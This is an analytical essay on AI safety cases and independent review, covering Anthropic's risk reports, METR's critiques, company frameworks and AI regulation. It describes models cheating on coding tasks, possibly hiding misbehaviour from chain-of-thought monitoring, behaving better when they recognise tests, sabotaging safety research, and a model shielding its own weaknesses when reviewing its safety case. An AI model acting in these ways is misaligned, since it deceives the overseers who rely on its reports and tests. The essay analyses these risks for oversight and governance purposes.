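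That description of the difficulty is fair, but it means that OpenAI can meet its own requirement with documentation that falls short of a safety case. A team could describe its monitoring and containment in detail without showing that they make the run safe enough, much as the operators of chemical sites described their safety management. The leaders who hold the vetoes would decide whether to send such a document back.

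Besides those leaders, the readers 卜 mentions are internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and auditors, who should get enough access to check the case. None of them is a regulator. The public would learn the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but the guidelines, as 卜 describes them, do not commit OpenAI to publishing the safety cases themselves. Lord Cullen wanted an operator to demonstrate safety both to itself and to a regulator, but OpenAI's guidelines only provide for OpenAI demonstrating safety to itself.

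### What the companies promise to write

The main safety frameworks commit developers to different documents. OpenAI produces a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how well its protections work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, to make recommendations. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind uses "safety case" to mean an analysis of how the company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue goals of their own, and it has since turned to publishing risk reports.

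| Developer | Promised document | When | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Before release | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee oversees |
| OpenAI (guidelines of 2026) | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | Before starting or continuing a frontier training run | Several senior leaders, each with a veto |
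| Google DeepMind (2025) | Safety case | Before release of a model with a critical capability, and before some large internal uses | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Anthropic (2025) | Affirmative case | Once a model could do much of the company's AI research | Senior executives; high-risk cases also go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors |

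In every row, the people who give approval belong to the company or its governing bodies. They know far more about the model than an outsider would, but they also bear the consequences of refusing. A reactor developer's managers face the same conflict, but they also have to persuade ONR.

The documents also differ in who makes the argument. DeepMind's writers have to argue that the remaining risk is manageable. OpenAI's two reports supply evidence about a model and its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. The writers may be less tempted to explain away bad results if their readers make that judgement. But unless the group writes down its reasoning, an outsider who reads both reports won't know why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

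OpenAI writes for regulators in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026. It explains how the company's safety practices fit the emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes those practices in general, so a regulator who wanted to know why a particular model was safe enough to release would need an argument about that model.

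## What happened when Anthropic put its risk arguments to METR?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic put its risk arguments through four rounds of review with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. METR can ask questions, look at some of the company's internal evidence and publish a verdict, but it can't refuse permission as ONR can. In the first three rounds, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found more and more fault with the company's reasons.

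### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic had promised an affirmative case in its safety policy, and it practised for this by writing one about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe.

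The company considered nine ways it could happen. The model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, for example, or distort decisions inside a major government. Three general claims supported the low rating for all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
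3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The first two are arguments from inability, and the third is closer to an argument from trustworthiness.

Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on. One was that training had not punished the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model punished for this may learn to leave such thoughts out rather than stop having them.

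Anthropic at first replied that the amount of this kind of pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had only asked a follow-up question about a fact that its judgement depended on, without accusing Anthropic of anything. An ONR inspector would have called the question a regulatory query.

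METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so it arranged to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in its final review, dated 28 October. It agreed fully with the first general claim and mostly with the other two. An earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The two sides settled more issues than these totals suggest, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

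Many of the remaining objections concerned what Toulmin would call the warrant. For example:

- Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 with malicious prompts as a sign of its limited ability. METR thought this was barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.
- Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors found the problem. METR replied that the misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the test revealed little about whether auditors would find something rare or subtle.
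- During training, the model's cheating on programming tasks and its written remarks about cheating had declined at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the remarks would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR did not think it was obvious what to expect in that case.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the second claim. METR accepted that Opus 4 would struggle to conceal a complicated plan, but not that it would struggle to conceal simple thoughts. A model might recognise a test, or act on an unwanted goal, almost by instinct and without writing anything down. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

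Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal review. The team could see all the redacted passages, according to Anthropic (2025). Much like METR, they endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic said it largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern in them. It also said the exercise had led it to revise its account of the dangers and change how it trains models.

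### Claude Opus 4.6, February and March 2026

Anthropic wrote the next report to meet a commitment, whereas the previous one had been practice. It had found it hard to judge whether its newest models had crossed the capability threshold that would require such a report. To avoid what it called "difficult and subjective assessments", it promised to write one for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was the first model to need one, and its report again rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

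The supporting argument had changed with the model. Anthropic no longer claimed that the model failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. It now made four general claims:

1. Its normal training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
2. Its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
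4. Limits on its ability to plan and to reason in secret make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, one dated 11 February and another shared on 3 March. It also saw five passages that the public could not and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR recommends reading its review of the February version because that was the report as METR first received it. The summaries of the two reviews give the same findings almost word for word, so Anthropic's revisions did not remove the main objections.

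METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates the third claim "Uncertain". METR and outside testers had seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in minor ways, such as cheating, that the alignment assessment had not caught. The assessment might therefore have missed worse misbehaviour too. METR also expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial and to behave better in them than it otherwise would.

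This weakens the second claim too, even if the assessment did find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced a model with dangerous goals. If an assessment that would detect such goals 80% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds none, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the assessment might detect dangerous goals only 30% of the time, and the same result would lower the chance only to about 7%. These invented numbers illustrate why METR described its main disagreement as being about the assessment's "sensitivity".

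METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. Anthropic had also made few predictions about which long tasks the model would fail at, so little could prove it wrong. It had not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals either.

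The two sides settled several other points in private. For example, METR had raised a significant issue about whether training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan of the tasks and said that people had checked the 4% on which the scan had failed. METR then downgraded the issue to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

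METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, but said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. It was reasonable to consider this evidence, but it wasn't available to the people who decided to release the model. It is also better evidence about the model's abilities than about hidden sabotage, which people might not notice for a long time.

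### A survey that could not support its conclusion

As well as sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 considered the danger that AI could automate research and development. The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model.

In May, METR published its harshest verdict so far, that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey and is a minor form of arguing from ignorance.

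METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had asked only whether AI could replace researchers. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone, and that this could also be dangerous. Even a perfect survey showing that no researcher was replaceable would not have ruled out a dangerous speedup.

On the evidence in the section alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed only because, since the release, its own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

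METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the section. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The changes could correct how Anthropic described the survey, but better evidence would have required a better survey or a different kind of measurement.

### The August report's argument about misalignment

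Anthropic's next general report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Its 186 pages deal with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the misalignment part the most formalised. The main models in that part are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one the company calls Model 2.

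In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, eight numbered claims support the rating for misalignment. They are easier to follow when grouped by the kind of misalignment they concern:

- Overall rating: the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low.
  - Misalignment that Anthropic knows about: the expected harm is low (Claim 2), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5).
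  - Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts: the expected harm is low (Claim 4), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5).
  - Unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour: it is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3), and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it does (Claim 6).
  - Misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered: the risk is low (Claim 8).
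  - Support for the whole argument: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly (Claim 1), and Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong (Claim 7).

After these claims, Anthropic assesses each specific pathway to disaster, lists the limitations of the argument and gives its overall rating.

The third branch is the most delicate because Anthropic is less sure of its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than against the other kinds. It spends about ten pages on Claim 5 and less than one on Claim 6. The low rating therefore depends heavily on Claim 3, that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

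Claim 3 has four sub-claims: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how these particular models were trained, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four. This can be sound, because several reasons can together justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they are independent. If Mythos 5 recognises tests and earlier models did too, the first and last sub-claims could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations, as well as the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

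Making Claim 7 a separate numbered claim was also useful, because a critic who thinks of a new pathway knows exactly which part of the argument it defeats. The sliding gate diagram had no equivalent claim about its list of hazards. METR had already identified a similar step, from low risk on each pathway to low risk overall, in its reviews of the two sabotage reports, and agreed with it both times.

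### From "very low" to "low"

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most of the coverage focused on the new misalignment rating. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its February general report, then "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a report on a model called Mythos Preview. In its August general report, it raised the rating to "low".

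Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, although it still thought known behaviour of this kind was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. According to a news story on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic's reasons for the change included greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The company said its existing arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating, but that it had chosen the more cautious one.

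This illustrates why Hawkins and colleagues want a separate confidence argument. Anthropic had become less sure how far to trust its argument about the models, though it had found no flaw in it, and it let that doubt affect the rating. That is better than repeating the old rating with a footnote. But a reader can't get to "low" from the eight claims, because by the company's own account they support a lower rating. To check the rating, the reader would need to know how much extra risk the uncertainty adds and why that raises the rating by one step rather than two.

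METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led METR to make small wording changes and improve part of its methodology, but did not change any conclusion.

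Reviewers who have only the text can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as the company describes it. They could notice that two of the sub-claims might fail together. They probably would not have discovered the pilot report's mistake about training pressure, because Anthropic found it only after METR asked for details about the evidence.

METR's two reviews of the August report also cover only misalignment and automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revealed there that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build such weapons had not covered a large number of contractors' conversations for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming things that it did not have to. His overall view is moderately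 positive, provided that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

### Claude reviews the argument about itself

Right after the overall rating, Anthropic includes about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The assessment is about Claude, so Claude is not an independent reviewer.

Claude's approval of the argument would be almost no evidence that Claude is safe, because a well-meaning model would endorse a sound argument, and a model with dangerous goals, if it were capable enough to matter, would have every reason to endorse it too. Clymer and colleagues' fourth type of argument, deference, does rely on the judgement of AI advisers, but only once people have other grounds for trusting them, and here the model's trustworthiness is still in question.

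Criticism from Claude is more useful, since people can check it without trusting Claude. If Claude points out that two sub-claims depend on the same assumption, an engineer can check whether they do. A language model can also compare page 40 with page 140 without getting tired, which helps in a report this long. Someone would still have to sort through the results, as with the older models that Yu and colleagues tested.

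Relying on such a review is still risky, because a model could protect a particular weakness by offering sensible criticisms of everything else. The review would look thorough, which would make the weakness harder to notice. Anthropic can limit this risk by using Claude's comments in addition to the human reviews. It could also give the same report to models from other companies and investigate any problem they find that Claude doesn't mention.

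### The dispute over the early-warning threshold

The part of the August report on automated research led to a sharper disagreement. By then, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research explains the speed-up, rather than, say, a larger supply of computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its reviews of Anthropic's research and gives only her own opinion.

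A factor of two may sound modest. Cotra explains why it would mean that AI was speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If the growth in computing power stays the same, the improvement in methods has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
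2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, then the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, which gives 4 to 9.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. She ends up with about 10.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

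In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

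METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, alongside a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In the second study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

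The dispute is more about how to act on an estimate this close to the threshold than about the measurement itself. If the best estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower, the chance that it exceeds two is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, which lowers the chance, but not enough to rule it out. OpenAI gave up its claim of inability for Astra once it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and by that standard Anthropic's private wording would have been enough to trigger the warning. Anthropic's own rule depends on what the company observes or expects, and a company can honestly say that it doesn't expect something it considers plausible.

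METR's reading makes more sense for an early warning, which is only useful if it comes before people are certain. Its criticism of the public wording is even stronger. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell that the company also thought the opposite was plausible. The public and private versions had much the same central estimate, as Loba and colleagues would want, but only the private one made the uncertainty clear.

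Anthropic's public position also changed in November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its securities filing in the week of METR's review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought the company had already crossed it.

METR was writing about the situation in July, while the filing was about what might happen soon, so the filing doesn't show that METR won the argument. Anthropic could say what it did in the filing and still maintain that it was right in August. The timing doesn't prove that the review led to the statement either, since a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

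### Which objections changed the argument?

METR's questions improved Anthropic's arguments mainly when someone at Anthropic could find the answer by checking. The correction about training pressure is the clearest case, because it changed a fact that the argument relied on. In the same round, METR asked Anthropic to summarise redacted evidence about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shown METR. This changed only the wording, but it was useful because it told the public that the evidence existed and that an outsider had seen it.

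The private answers about Opus 4.6 are harder to classify. They satisfied METR, which withdrew one objection and downgraded others, but Anthropic had not included the information in the version of the report that METR reviewed. Someone who read only that version would have had the same reasons for doubt that METR had at first. Under Yuan and Kelly's rules for a review, the developer's answer becomes part of the argument so that the next reader can challenge it, whereas here the next reader has to take METR's word that the answers were good.

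METR repeated the objections that called for new research. In October 2025, its recommendations included finding ways to establish an upper limit on the abilities of models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours, making more predictions in advance about what a model will be able to do, and testing whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. In March 2026, METR complained that there was too little evidence for an upper limit, too few predictions that could turn out false, and no in-depth analysis of whether the model recognised tests. Five months is a short time for this kind of research, but Anthropic released a more capable model without waiting for it.

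The visible change on the last of these points by August was that Anthropic named it as a limitation, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". This is more honest than leaving it out, but it doesn't make the tests more sensitive, so the calculation about clean results applies to Mythos 5 as much as to Opus 4.6.

The argument about automated research improved the most. In May, METR had objected that Anthropic considered only full automation and relied on a survey, and it had recommended indicators that would give earlier notice of progress. By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up itself and had at least one such indicator, though Anthropic may have been moving in that direction anyway. METR could use the new evidence to calculate a figure and argue about whether 1.97 was close enough to two, which nobody could have done with the survey.

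## Who can make an AI developer answer, and how free is the assessor?

Anthropic answered METR's questions because it had agreed to, and METR could not have forced it to. By contrast, a reactor designer that refuses to answer ONR's questions doesn't get its design accepted. By late 2026 governments had gained some power over AI developers, though in the United States this was mostly the power to receive documents.

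### What the law requires

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act is older and stronger, and comes with a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how developers can comply.

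| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer owes | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | A public safety framework and reports of safety incidents | Technical documentation and, under the Code, a safety framework and a Model Report |
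| Who reads it | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the authorities can do | The Attorney General can sue for penalties, but nobody can refuse a release | The same | The Commission can demand information, test the model, impose fines, and restrict or recall the model |
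| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

SB 53 is closer to Greenblatt's risk report than to a safety case. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to show that the risk is acceptable. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publishes a weak argument therefore probably doesn't break the law, though one that publishes nothing could.

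New York's legislature passed a bill that went further and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped this ban and followed California's text closely.

A developer that signs the European Code has to produce something much more like a safety case. In the Model Report, it has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are defeaters, and the AI Office can question the developer about them. But the developer only has to submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, and it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can act against a model it considers dangerous, whereas ONR can wait until the designer has persuaded it. A developer can also decline to sign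 the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to comply with the Act another way.

These rules mostly apply when a company releases a model, but a model can do a lot inside a company before the public hears of it. California partly fills this gap by normally requiring large developers to send a confidential summary every three months. Ziosi thinks the state still needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and some response to the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

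Britain has the AI Security Institute but no comparable law. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. That month, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (House of Commons, 2026). The business committee invited four developers to give evidence, and one of its proposed questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

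### The terms of an invitation

Where the law doesn't give an assessor access, the developer sets the terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions, with reasons and evidence.

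The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic thinks architecture details seldom matter to a risk assessment, and a leak could be damaging because evaluators also work with competitors. When the details do matter, Anthropic can share them by special approval.

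Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Anything, except that Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories; the evaluator may say whether it thinks they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including how training and safeguards work in practice | The same as at level 2 |

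At the top level, Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it can redact. METR can say publicly what access it had. This is much better than a veto, because readers at least learn that something is missing. If Anthropic stretched a category to cover an embarrassing result, METR could object in public but could not restore the passage.

These terms are new. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication of the review. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, had extensive access but worked under a similar condition when it reviewed the biological and chemical section of the February report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and another 110 pages of material, and answered more than 70 questions in two months.

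Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. Both see confidential records and keep most of them secret. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR's team has an enforceable contract with a company that chose to invite it, but no such authority backs the team.

Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. It would like a pooled fund or governments to pay for this work eventually, but neither source exists yet. For now, it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations. It is also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, which would fund the trials themselves.

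### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows how much these terms matter. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

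According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and relied on records and conversations.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

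The measurable part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

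METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus.

In this study Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, which is broader than the agreed categories in its October terms. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

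| METR's conclusion | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast | How far the estimate moves under other assumptions, and the trend for models that the public can use | The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't run |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | Whether the published benchmark ranges are compatible with this | How METR weighed the evidence that Anthropic redacted |
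| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Whether METR considered the obvious alternatives, such as hiring and computing power | METR's reading of the interviews and internal data |

In Toulmin's terms, the public received the claim and a careful qualifier but little of the data. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. A second assessor might therefore have reached a different figure from the same files.

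The qualifier is also easy to omit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), highlighted another of METR's conclusions, that it had found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He regretted the redactions there, with good reason, because people deciding whether to slow AI development need to know how hard METR looked for a bottleneck and what it would have counted as one.

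### Redactions that matter and redactions that don't

Earlier redactions had deprived readers of much less. Anthropic removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR (2026) had seen all five and judged that publishing them would have hurt Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it would have worded one of the labels slightly differently. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the text.

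By contrast, 春夏冬 reports that the private version of the August risk report contained real examples of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and described how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

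So a reader can't assume that redacted evidence is neutral. In this case it made the system look less safe, and the public learned this only because METR said so in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed but didn't. The most useful thing an assessor can say about a redaction is whether the missing evidence makes the system look more or less safe. It is honest for an assessor to say only that they relied on material they can't show, but adding that the material made them more worried gives a regulator something to follow up.

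If a developer redacts a document that it publishes to comply with SB 53, it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports by outside assessors such as METR.

### Parliament asks for the full version

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for either the complete METR report or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic had a week to reply, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

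White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but gave one reason for all the redactions: the omitted material is highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

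Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He conceded there could be a case against publishing the material, but said this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. White's reason justifies keeping the report from competitors, but a committee of MPs isn't a competitor. Anthropic had already let METR's staff read everything in it, and California's law assumes that officials can receive summaries of risk in confidence. If METR's findings are important enough for a British parliamentary committee to act on, the committee needs some way to test them.

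White could have replied for Anthropic that METR's team works under a contract, whereas a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce against MPs, because parliamentary privilege protects them from being sued for what they say in the House. Few MPs could interpret training data in any case. The committee could have the AI Security Institute or a technical adviser it trusts read the report and say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, without giving every member a copy.

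Commons committees can formally send for papers, but they have no practical way to compel a company based in California to hand them over. Byrne can still make a refusal public, and he has done so.

### Is METR independent enough?

As far as its disclosures show, METR has no shares or fees that depend on Anthropic's success, but it does need AI companies' cooperation. According to its home page, it has previously partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have provided access and free use of their models. An evaluator that angered all of them would have much less to evaluate, so it might soften its conclusions without being asked.

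METR's record gives some reassurance about its independence. In May, METR said that Anthropic's section on automated research did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had publicly denied crossing. Anthropic widened METR's access between those two reviews. But METR has agreed every time that the overall risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an invited assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, which is when independence would matter most.

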